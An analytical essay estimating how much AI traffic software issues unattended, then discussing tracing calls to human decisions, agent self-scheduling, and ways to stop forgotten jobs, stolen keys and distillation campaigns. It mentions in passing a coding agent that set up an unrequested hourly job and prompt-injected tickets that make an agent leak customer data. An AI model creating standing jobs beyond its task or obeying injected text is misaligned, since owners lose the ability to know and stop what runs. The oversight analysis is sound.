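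The errors may also cancel, though the published figures don't show whether they do. If 10 of the API's 26 percentage points came from questions people typed into other companies' chatbots, and 10 of the remaining 74 came from background features, software's share would still be 26 percent.

### OpenAI and the missing ChatGPT total

OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to PYMNTS. By the end of March 2026 the rate was more than 15 billion, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*, which summarizes OpenAI's funding announcement. At 15 billion a minute, the API would process 648 trillion tokens a month, close to Google's API rate at the time.

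To turn this into a share, we need a token total for ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't publish. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) analyses messages on consumer plans but gives rankings and trends instead of totals. It also leaves out business accounts and Codex, where software probably issues more of the calls. A Barclays analyst quoted by PYMNTS estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's consumer products used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini, but Google doesn't give a separate figure for Gemini either.

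A weaker source allows a rough calculation. The website Feedough reports that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion queries a day, or 75 billion a month. That is just under three a day for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, which is plausible, though the figure is second-hand and may be old. If each query uses 2,000 tokens, including everything the app sends with it, ChatGPT would use 150 trillion tokens a month and the API would account for 81 percent of OpenAI's traffic. At 10,000 tokens per query, ChatGPT would use 750 trillion and the API's share would be 46 percent.

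One company's API share is a poor guide to the industry's, because the share differs so much between companies. OpenAI's is probably well above Google's, since Google puts its models into Search and a dozen other products with over a billion users each, while OpenAI has one very large consumer product. The share was even higher at the regional service in the *BurstGPT* study, where about 95 percent of calls came through the API.

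Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a global average in June 2026 that is too low to use for a world total. According to The American Bazaar, he said that the average person in the world now used about 100,000 tokens a month. For 8.3 billion people that comes to 830 trillion tokens a month, but Google alone had reported almost four times as much two weeks earlier. Altman was loosely comparing today's average person with the heaviest user of six years ago.

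His other figure, quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), is more useful: OpenAI's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. Even if every call contained 100,000 tokens, that would be a million calls a month, or one every 2.6 seconds day and night. Nobody types requests that fast, so software must issue nearly all of this user's calls, even if the user's initial requests led to them.

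### What OpenRouter's records add

The Google and OpenAI figures measure how much traffic goes through an API, but not how much of it comes from programs. The best public evidence on that comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to several hundred models through one API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers could not see the text of the calls, but the records include token counts, timing, and whether each call ended in a tool request.

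The share of calls that end in a tool call, taken from that last field, is a good estimate of the share that agents issue for themselves. In a simple agent loop, software issues every call except the first, and every call except the last ends in a tool call, so the two totals are equal. The estimate leaves out labeling jobs and other programs that don't use tools.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that the share of tokens from calls ending in a tool call was rising. The average input per call also grew, from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400. Most of the growth in input came from programming, where calls often had more than 20,000 tokens of input. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11 percent in early 2025 to more than 50 percent by late in the year.

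OpenRouter's next study, *State of AI, 2026* (2026), covers much more traffic. It reports 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. API keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic sent 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. At those shares, traffic from agentic keys grew about 190-fold and all other traffic about 12-fold.

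Agentic keys also carry some calls issued by people. If software issues 89 percent of the traffic on these keys, as it does for the coding agents in the *TraceLab* logs, then it issues at least 0.79 × 0.89 = 70 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. If the other keys all belonged to pipelines and labeling jobs, the figure would be 91 percent. Software needs to issue only about 63 percent of the tokens on agentic keys to account for most of OpenRouter's tokens, so it is safe to say that software issued most of OpenRouter's traffic in November.

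OpenRouter's traffic is not a safe guide to all AI traffic. It excludes use of ChatGPT and the Gemini app, as well as open models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. In the 2025 data, more than half of the tokens sent to open models were for roleplay, which is unlikely to be true of banks or insurers. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a representative lens on AI use, but most of them work for OpenRouter, and the roleplay figure suggests otherwise.

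Programming already accounted for more than half of the tokens in late 2025, but agentic keys accounted for only 19 percent in December. Either much of that programming came from people asking for code in ordinary conversations, or OpenRouter's test for an agentic key missed many coding agents at first. If the test missed them, part of the rise to 79 percent comes from better detection. The November level matters more for estimating current traffic than the size of the rise.

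OpenRouter currently handles about 1.1 quadrillion tokens a month, but these also can't simply be added to the providers' totals, because OpenRouter passes each call to a company that runs the model. Google's API rate, for example, probably already includes calls to Gemini made through OpenRouter.

### A low, middle and high estimate

A rough estimate of software's share of all tokens requires three numbers: the API's share of all tokens (*a*), the software-issued share of API tokens (*p*), and the software-issued share of tokens in the providers' own products (*q*). The estimate is *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*.

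For *a*, the low value is Google's 26 percent. Adding OpenAI's API and the two guesses for ChatGPT to Google's May figures gives 32 to 37 percent, so the middle value is 35 percent. The high value is 50 percent, which would require all other providers together to add about 1.4 quadrillion API tokens a month and none from their own products. Anthropic would supply a good part of that, since the Barclays analyst thought it led in business use by a "decent margin". API traffic has also grown a lot since the spring.

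I base the values for *p* on OpenRouter's data. For the middle value, 70 percent, I count everything outside the agentic keys as typed by a person. For the high value, 91 percent, I count it all as software-issued. For the low value, 35 percent, I halve the agentic share because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers.

Much less evidence is available for *q*. The low value is about 3 percent, which would be right if the only software-issued tokens in Google's own products came from its engineers' coding agents. The high value, 60 percent, is the share of calls that software issued in Microsoft's Enterprise Chat. The middle value, 30 percent, is a guess about halfway between them.

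| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| API's share of all tokens (*a*) | 26% | 35% | 50% |
| Software-issued share of API tokens (*p*) | 35% | 70% | 91% |
| Software-issued share in providers' own products (*q*) | 3% | 30% | 60% |
| **Software-issued share of all tokens** | **11%** | **44%** | **76%** |

This range is too wide to show whether software or people issue most AI traffic. The values in the low and high columns are unlikely because each requires all three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. But the value in the middle column is close enough to half that a modest change in one assumption can move it to either side of half.

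All three columns also assume that Microsoft and the Chinese providers resemble Google and OpenAI, since the traffic logs described earlier cover only some of their models and products. They assume that software issues the same share of an agent's tokens as of its calls, which slightly understates software's share because later calls in a loop are longer. They exclude models that companies run on their own machines. The token totals date from spring 2026 and OpenRouter's agentic share from November, so the middle estimate is a little too high for the spring. It is probably too low for now, if API use has continued to grow faster than the rest.

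### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, with the other two at their middle values, shows where better data would help.

| Assumption changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| API's share of all tokens | 40% | 50% |
| Software-issued share of API tokens | 32% | 51% |
| Software-issued share in own products | 26% | 64% |

The providers' own products affect the estimate most, because they account for about two-thirds of the tokens and nobody outside the companies knows how many calls they make per message. With the middle values for the API, software's share of all tokens passes half once *q* reaches 39 percent. If all calls were equally long, *q* would reach that level at an average of 1.65 calls per typed message. Microsoft's Enterprise Chat is well above that average, at 2.5, while a search summary that takes one call per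 query is well below it.

Counting AI Overviews as calls that nobody asked for could push the middle estimate past half. They would need to make up only about a tenth of the tokens in providers' own products, on top of the 30 percent already assumed. But that would answer a different question, because a person typed each search.

Counting calls instead of tokens lowers the middle estimate. Programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones in 2025. If agents' calls today are longer than other calls by the same factor, agentic keys send about half of OpenRouter's calls, compared with 79 percent of its tokens. Software would then issue about 45 percent of API calls, and the middle estimate for all AI traffic would fall from 44 percent to about 35. Labeling jobs would raise it again because they make many short calls.

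Converting tokens to calls also changes the API's share of Google's traffic. At about 6,400 tokens per call, OpenRouter's average in late 2025, Google's API would have handled about 128 billion calls in May. That would be 15 percent of Google's calls if those in its own products were half as long as API calls, and 41 percent if they were twice as long. An estimate in calls is therefore even less certain than one in tokens.

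All of these figures include agents whose users are waiting for them, so the share of traffic with nobody involved is smaller. If the 27 percent minimum for Anthropic's tool calls held for all API tokens, unattended API traffic would make up at least 9 percent of all tokens at the middle value of *a*. The providers' background features would add to that. Altman expects "constant running proactive AI" to be the next phase over the coming year.

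Google and OpenAI could replace the weakest assumption by publishing how many messages people sent in each of their own products and how many model calls each product made. They wouldn't have to read anyone's messages, because an app can record that a user pressed "send" without recording the text. Splitting the token total the same way would remove the need to convert between units.

The most useful disclosure about API traffic would be a breakdown of the largest customers by type of product. These customers include the nearly 500 on Google Cloud that each used more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026.

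## Tracing a call back to a human decision

Software issues a large share of AI calls, but somebody decided to run that software. Whether the calls count as human-initiated depends on who decided, how long ago, and what they knew about the calls that would follow.

### Finding the last human decision

An analyst can trace any call backwards in four steps:

1. Find what sent the call, such as a typed message, a tool result, a timer or an incoming email.
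2. If software sent it, find who or what set that software going, and repeat until the answer is a person.
3. Record who the person was, when they decided, and what they specified.
4. Count the calls that lead back to the same decision. This number is the decision's *fan-out*.

Step 2 needs a rule for whose acts count as decisions. A customer who sends a complaint may trigger a call, but she hasn't decided that a model will read it, so the trace continues to whoever connected the model to the inbox. A later decision replaces an earlier one, so the trace stops at an engineer who rewrites a job's instructions or looks at the job and chooses to keep it, but not at one who never noticed the job.

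The online shop's hourly log check runs on a timer that the coding agent set while working on a repair the owner requested, say, six weeks ago. Her request is the last human decision in the chain, but she asked for a repair and didn't mention log checks. At 24 calls a day, about 1,000 calls now trace back to that request. The review script is easier to trace because the owner wrote it and specified exactly what it does. After a year, 73,000 calls trace back to her decision to write it.

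### What the records need to contain

In a larger organisation, tracing a call depends on what the software logged. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, requires each log entry to list the person or organisation at the start of the chain and every agent after that. The entry must also record which agent planned the action, which one carried it out, with what tool, and on whose authority.

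Many logs don't record enough to trace a call back to a person. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses an add-on that calls an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, so an analyst could trace the call to B but no further. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions that can be traced back through every step. A company could calculate this for a sample of its calls before claiming that a person is behind all of them.

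*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three reasons an agent's call may not be traceable to a person. The agent may act through an account that several people share or that belongs to nobody. It may serve several people without a record of who requested each task. Or the company's identity system may not link agents to people. According to the paper, all three problems can be fixed with existing standards.

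*AI Identity* (2026) is less optimistic about long chains, finding that no protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised an action three or four steps down. The two views are compatible if the chain crosses company boundaries. Inside one company, a reliable list of agents and their owners may be enough, but an outside company has to trust what the previous agent reported.

Providers and outsiders each see only part of the chain. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can link each call to an account but can't see what the agent did with the answer. Someone harassed by an agent sees the messages but not the account. After the Hugging Face break-in, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

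One way to trace a call is to put distinctive text, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. An authorised body then asks the provider to search its logs for that text within a narrow time window. This worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to evade it. But the search identifies only an account, and the account holder still has to find out which employee or script was responsible.

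### An invented day of seven million calls

Suppose a provider handles three kinds of traffic in a day, using invented numbers. People send 1,000,000 chat messages, each of which takes one call. They also give agents 50,000 prompts, each of which leads to 40 calls while the user waits. Another 200 pipelines, which people set up earlier, make 20,000 calls each.

| Source | Human decisions | Fan-out that day | Calls | Pass strict | Pass session | Pass setup |
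|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Agent prompts | 50,000 | 40 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Pipelines | 200 | 20,000 | 4,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000,000 |
| Total | 1,050,200 | 6.7 on average | 7,000,000 | 1,050,000 (15%) | 3,000,000 (43%) | 7,000,000 (100%) |

A human initiates 15, 43 or 100 percent of the calls, depending on the reading. The session figure changes with the number of calls the chat product makes per message. If each message took 2.5 calls, as in Microsoft's Enterprise Chat, the total would be 8.5 million calls and the three shares would be 12, 53 and 100 percent.

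The average fan-out is about seven calls per decision, but the calls are spread unevenly, and 200 decisions account for 57 percent of the traffic. As a result, the average call shares its decision with more than 11,000 other calls that day. If the pipelines have run unchanged for 300 days, each of those 200 decisions has led to six million calls.

A single working timer refutes the strict reading. The session reading is also false as a claim about every call, though it is a fair description of chat and of agents whose users are waiting. The setup reading holds for 100 percent of calls in the example only under the assumption that a person set up every pipeline, so that reading needs a separate test.

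### The case for the setup reading

A nightly program runs because a person wrote it, installed it on a server and arranged to pay for its calls. It is similar to an alarm clock, where the person who set it is responsible if it wakes the neighbours. A defender of the claim that such calls trace back to a human decision can argue that the delay between setting a timer and its going off makes no difference.

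Contract law works in much the same way. In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may adopt. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This applies even if the person doesn't know about the individual operations or the result is unexpected. The commentary describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

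Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, applies a similar idea to harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Both laws are good evidence that setting up a system can make someone answerable for it. Neither requires that the person knew a particular call would go out or could have prevented it. UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, and an optional article stops the other party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. In California, the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault. The setup reading therefore has limits even as an account of responsibility, and four kinds of case test them.

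### When nobody saw the inputs

The person who set up a nightly ticket sorter never saw most of the tickets it sends. Defenders of tracing those calls back to her can reply that she didn't need to. Philosophers use the word *tracing* for the idea that an earlier choice can make people responsible for something they couldn't control when it happened. A drunk driver may be responsible for hitting a pedestrian he was unable to avoid, because he chose to drink and should have known the risk.

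Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that people often could not have foreseen the outcome when they made the earlier decision. In one of his examples, Jeff makes himself rude at 15 to attract girls and, as a middle-aged manager, lays off employees cruelly. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, answer that Jeff only had to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, not that he would lay off employees.

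This reply works well for ordinary tickets, because the sorter's author knew customers would write in about late parcels and wrong sizes. It is weaker if a ticket contains hidden instructions that make an agent send customer data to a stranger. But an engineer in 2026 should know that such attacks happen, so she may still be to blame for not guarding against them.

It is hard to decide how broadly to describe what she foresaw. If she only had to foresee that "the model will receive some text", every call is foreseeable and the setup reading holds for every call. But then the fact that it holds is no evidence that anyone had control over the calls.

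A similar problem arises when nobody reads the output, as in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a letter template and didn't read the finished letter. It offered to accept $839,115.43, including interest, and Pintarich paid that amount.

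Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to cancel the interest, because nobody had reached a conclusion about it. Justice Kerr disagreed, writing that the office could not disown an official's act just because the letter differed from what the official intended, and that the law must recognise that decisions can occur "independently of human mental input."

Both opinions are a problem for the setup reading. The majority's reasoning implies that a person can start a system without having decided what it produces. Kerr's reasoning implies that the output can bind an institution whether or not anyone thought about it, so a binding output doesn't prove that a person decided. The case concerned a form letter and Australian administrative law, so it is only an analogy for model calls.

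### When the author has left

Programs often stay in use after the people who wrote them have left their jobs. One can still argue that the company is responsible because it uses the program. UNCITRAL's factors for attributing an action include who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits, but not who wrote it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that several parties may share responsibility, such as the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them.

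This reply is convincing as an account of responsibility, but by itself it doesn't support the claim that a human initiates every call, because a company is not a human. The reply holds if some person has taken over the program and knows what it does.

Researchers disagree about how much the person a call is traced to must know. In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) require that people can always trace a system's outcomes to at least one human in its design or operation. *Meaningful human control* (2021) is more demanding and requires the trace to lead to someone with a "proper moral and technical understanding" of the system. A programmer who wrote the code but has since left might meet the first condition, while an employee listed as its "owner" who has never opened it fails the second.

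Suppose the people who wrote 40 of the 200 pipelines have left and nobody has taken over. Those 40 pipelines make 800,000 calls a day, or 11 percent of the total, and the last person to make a decision about each one can no longer log in.

Companies can require someone to renew the decision to keep an agent running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends clear policies for agents that outlive the user session that authorised them, including whether their credentials expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation. Of these options, only fresh authorisation ensures that a person has recently looked at the job and decided it should continue.

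### When the purpose has changed

A marketing team sets up a pipeline to sort reviews as positive or negative for a monthly report. A year later, the refunds team starts using the labels to decide which customers to contact. The pipeline labels a review that reads "arrived three weeks late, but I love the lamp" as positive, so nobody offers that customer a refund for the postage.

The refunds team made a decision of its own, and it is more responsible for the missed refund than the marketing department is. But it didn't decide that the calls should go out, and it may not know how the instructions define "positive".

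The reply fails if nobody revisits the original decision. Suppose the company drops the monthly report but nobody turns off the pipeline. A person still initiated the calls in the sense of setting up the pipeline, but the reason for setting it up no longer exists.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a system can follow people's immediate reasons perfectly and still miss their more distant ones. For example, a pipeline may label every review exactly as instructed when nobody needs the labels any more, and the model is unlikely to notice. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without question. They argue that current models comply with nearly anything that doesn't break a firm rule.

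### When a model wrote the schedule or the prompt

Some agents can arrange their own future calls. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that can create reminders, schedule its own work sessions and set up recurring research tasks. In Letta Code, one of the systems that *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines, standing instructions require the agent to schedule a later run for any commitment that extends beyond the current turn. The software saves the prompt for that run.

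Calls that Springdrift's agent schedules trace back only partly to a human decision. A person installed the agent, gave it the scheduling tool and accepted its limits. By default, it can run at most 20 unattended cycles an hour, or 175,200 a year, with a budget of 500,000 tokens an hour. The person therefore decided that the agent may schedule work within those limits, but the agent determines which jobs exist, when they run and what the prompts contain.

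The shop's log check is a harder case for defenders of the setup reading, because the owner never agreed to any standing jobs. If setting up the agent is enough, the reading requires only that a person appear somewhere in a program's history, and a computer virus that spreads against its author's wishes would also qualify.

A better rule is that a person must have authorised jobs of that kind. Springdrift's scheduled research meets this rule if its owner knew about the feature, but the log check does not. If agents had created ten of the invented day's 200 pipelines without authorisation, the setup share would fall from 100 to 97 percent.

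*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes Hive, a coding system that lets agents schedule themselves. Hive doesn't use this feature in production because agents that maintained their own loops sometimes stopped without warning. An outside program now starts each agent and assigns its work, so tracing a call leads to whoever configured that program.

### The argument from delegation

Defenders could also answer all four objections by appealing to delegation. If a manager asks an assistant to organise a conference, she has authorised the assistant's emails to hotels. If the assistant asks a colleague to book the catering, the manager's authority covers that too. By the same reasoning, a person who gives an agent a task is behind every call that the agent and its subagents make.

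Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind support part of this argument. In their proposed framework, delegating a task also transfers authority and responsibility. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B answers to A for C's work and can't avoid responsibility by blaming C. Responsibility can therefore pass through a long chain without disappearing.

But the manager did not initiate each email. She delegated the conference so that she wouldn't have to decide when to write to which hotel. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from handing a simple job to a subroutine, and anyone who traces each email to her decision has to say which of the two she did. A subroutine makes calls that a person specified in advance, but an agent that picks its own next step does not. If she delegated the work, the agent had some discretion over which calls to make, and her decision covers the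 task rather than the calls.

The chain can also become too long for the person at the top to follow. Tomašev and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to expect a user to audit distant subagents. They warn against including people who lack meaningful control "merely to absorb liability". Citing a software author who has since left as proof of human control comes close to doing this.

One proposal is that at certain points an agent should either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Accepting liability protects the user from the cost of a mistake, but only asking again puts a recent human decision behind the calls that follow.

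Under the setup reading, nearly all current traffic probably traces back to a person, because somebody installed nearly every program that calls a model. This supports the claim that a person is responsible for the calls, but it supports the claim that a person controls them only where someone still knows which calls are going out and why, and could act on that knowledge.

### Whether unattended calls make a system an agent

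An AI system can start work without a person present and still be a tool rather than an agent. A nightly ticket sorter, for example, runs with nobody there, but it doesn't control when it runs, what it reads or what happens to the labels.

Researchers faced the same question about payroll software in the 1990s. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again." While discussing IBM's looser definition, they ask what would follow if the program called itself on a certain day of the month, but don't answer.

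Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, a timer would solve at most the second problem. Today's labels don't normally change tomorrow's tickets, so the ticket sorter isn't an agent either. A thermostat is an agent because it changes the temperature it senses. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and admit that their definition is probably too broad to be useful without further conditions. They also allow an agent's agenda to come from its designer, so a system can meet their definition without choosing its own goals.

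The sorter is also a tool by Karnofsky's test, unless the company lets its labels trigger refunds automatically. In that case, the sorter would be part of an agent in his sense, even though the same calls would go out at the same times.

Scales of autonomy focus more on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The absence of a user isn't enough to place software at the observer level, because the agent at that level also plans all its tasks. When a company's ticket sorter runs overnight, the staff seem to have a similar role to observers, but the sorter doesn't belong at this level because it plans nothing.

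*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale with a level called "consultant", at which the AI plays a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". The sorter does much simpler work than a consultant, yet a timer, not a person, invokes it. Who starts a system is separate from how much the system decides, so a single scale can't rank both.

A more direct test is whether later calls would change if the model's outputs were different. If an engineer replaced a ticket sorter's labels with random ones, it would still send the next night's tickets at the usual time, but randomizing a coding agent's outputs would immediately change its next call. With random outputs, an agent that schedules its own runs might never run again, or might run every hour.

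On the hypothetical day, nobody is present for the four million pipeline calls, but if the pipelines are all simple sorters, the model's outputs don't affect which calls are sent. The model has the most influence over the 1.95 million agent calls that follow the typed prompts, and a user is waiting during those. Unattended calls would therefore be the wrong traffic to count as evidence of agency.

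One AI companion system in *A Life of Its Own* prompts the model to choose between exploration, creation, outreach and rest. If the model chooses outreach, the user may receive a message she didn't ask for and take it as a sign that the companion was thinking of her. The model chose to write, but a developer made outreach one of the options.

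## Stopping calls that no one is making by hand

Scheduled traffic continues until someone acts to stop it, even after people stop typing requests. Suppose the whole staff of the company that sorts 20,000 support tickets a night quit on a Friday. Their own questions to the model would end that afternoon, but the sorter would keep running every night as long as customers kept writing and the company's card could be charged.

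People can't stop a scheduled job just by making no requests, so the claim that a human initiates every call isn't reassuring for such jobs. To stop one, somebody has to know that it exists, have permission to stop it, and choose a method that works on the calls in question.

### Six ways to stop a job

| Action | Who can take it | What keeps running | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the job | Anyone with a working key for the project | The timer that starts the next job | Programs that need the full results |
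| Disable the schedule | Whoever controls the server or app that holds it | Runs under way and batches already in the queue | Usually nothing |
| Revoke the API key | The customer's administrators, or the provider | Jobs that use other keys | Every other program that uses this key |
| Set a spending or rate limit | The customer's administrators, or the provider | All calls below the limit | Other jobs under the same limit |
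| Suspend the account | The provider | The operator's other accounts, and models from other providers | Everything the customer runs through the account |
| Withdraw the model | The provider | Programs that can switch to another model | Every other customer's use of that model |

Cancelling is the only one of the six designed for a batch that the provider has already accepted. According to Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch*, a customer can cancel at any time before processing ends, but the cancellation may not stop any of the remaining requests if they can't be interrupted. OpenAI's *Cancel batch* says that any finished results stay available in the output file after a customer cancels. If the ticket sorter's batch stops after 12,000 tickets, someone has to find the other 8,000, or those customers may wait for a reply from a department that never received their complaint.

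Disabling the timer prevents the next run but doesn't stop the current one. An engineer should disable the timer before cancelling the current batch, because otherwise the timer could submit a new batch after the cancellation. Finding the timer is often harder. It may be on a server, in a database, or in an employee's ChatGPT account. The online shop's owner can't disable the hourly log check because she doesn't know that her coding agent created it.

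Revoking the key stops new calls even if nobody can find the schedule. The program still runs every hour, but the provider rejects its calls. If the shop uses one key for the log check, the review script and the help assistant on its website, revoking it disables all three. Giving each job its own key avoids this. Cancelling a batch through the API also requires a valid key, so the engineer should cancel the batch before revoking the only key.

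### Spending limits and rate limits

A hard spending limit can stop a job when no one is watching. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes hard limits, which make further calls fail, from alerts, which send a notification and let traffic continue. A hard limit can cover one project or the whole organisation. It takes a moment to apply, so spending can slightly exceed it. The guide doesn't cover batches already queued when spending reaches the limit, so a company that relies on the limit to stop them should test it with a small batch.

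A hard limit only pauses a faulty job's calls, because the limit resets at the start of the next monthly cycle. If the job hits its limit on the 20th, its calls resume automatically on the 1st unless someone has repaired or stopped the job.

Customers also can't assume that a limit will keep working as it did when they set it. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that he could finally publish a demo without risking "accidental bankruptcy", because OpenAI would reject any calls over the cap. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes different terms, under which calls over the budget would "continue to be processed without interruption." Customers can now choose either behaviour. If someone set a cap in 2024 and never checked it, it may not have blocked calls for part of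 the time since.

Rate limits restrict how much a project can use a model in a given period, as OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains. They slow a runaway job but don't stop it. OpenAI also sets limits for each customer, but these are a weak safeguard against steady growth. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, customers move to higher tiers automatically as they spend more, which usually raises their rate limits too.

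A spending limit on a cheap model can allow a great many calls. The ticket sorter costs $0.00007 per call, or $42 for a 30-day month at full price, so its owner might set a hard limit of $60. Suppose that halfway through the month, with $21 spent, a bug makes the program send the same 20,000 tickets over and over at ten calls a second. The remaining $39 pays for about 557,000 calls, so the program runs for 15 and a half hours before it reaches the limit. The company loses very little money, but if each label triggers an email, every customer could receive about 28. A counter in the program that stops it after 25,000 calls in a night would prevent nearly all of the repeated calls and emails.

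### Suspending accounts and withdrawing models

A provider can suspend an account without the customer's cooperation or any knowledge of the customer's schedules, but it can cut off only its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.4 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the studio was also using other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and make profile pictures, so Anthropic shared its findings with those companies.

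A mistaken suspension can be very disruptive for an honest customer. If the provider suspends the language-learning app described earlier because its traffic looks automated, 1,000 learners lose their lessons at once.

Withdrawing a model affects every customer who uses it, so it is a poor way to stop one job. Providers normally announce retirements in advance, which gives customers time to switch their programs to a newer model. A job that nobody looks after may fail on the retirement date, unless the program falls back on another model. Such a failure is one of the few ways a forgotten job ends without anyone meaning to end it.

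### Stolen keys

In February 2026 a thief used a stolen key to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models. The victim, a firm of three developers in Mexico, normally spent about $180 a month, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. The charges appeared on its bill after about 48 hours of misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the firm faced bankruptcy unless Google reduced the bill, and that affected developers were asking for basic guardrails.

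The thief spent about $1,700 an hour on average. At that rate, a hard limit of $360, twice the firm's usual monthly bill, would have cut off the calls within 13 minutes, plus any delay in enforcing it. An alert at $360 would have gone out at the same moment, but each hour that nobody read it would have cost another $1,700.

A smaller theft shows why companies need to watch the provider's records as well as their own. In *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer describes on Google's forum how a key was exposed in code that a web app sends to its visitors' browsers. An automated scanner found the key and ran up about $2,200 in charges in a burst in late April. None of those calls passed through the developer's app, so the app's own traffic would have looked normal. The developer revoked the key and removed the card from the account.

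The longest of these thefts did most of its damage to outsiders. Criminals broke into several companies and stole their AI keys. Anthropic found that they used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they attacked other organisations with it, including a French retail chain. Revoking a key can protect people its owner has never dealt with, as well as save the owner money.

### Mass querying to copy a model

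Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid doing it with Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 false accounts.

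Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, concentrated on a few abilities such as coding and tool use, with coordinated timing across accounts, so no individual request had to look suspicious. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for more than 13 million of the requests, while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so withdrawing the older model would presumably have delayed MiniMax by about a day.

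How long the first campaigns went undiscovered is hard to establish. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) date campaigns against American developers to at least late 2024. OpenAI was warning about the practice by early 2025, so at least one developer noticed within months of that date.

Anthropic counted a later campaign quickly but took much longer to stop it. In a letter to US senators, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had sent 28.8 million requests through more than 25,000 false accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026, Lawfare reported. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the letter's date as June 10, five days after that period ended. In September, however, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million. Either most of the calls came after June 5, or the first count missed many of them. At its peak,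 the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group.

Suspending an account therefore works well against a customer who has one account and wants to keep it, but much less well against an organisation that can get thousands. Acting quickly matters more here than with most unwanted calls, because a ban can't recover answers the organisation has already saved.

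### Models that run on one's own machines

Anthropic also warned in February that if a developer publishes a distilled model, the model's abilities spread beyond any single government's control. The same is true of any model whose developer releases the *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, where programs can call it without a key or account that the developer could shut off. The developer can remove the files from its website but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

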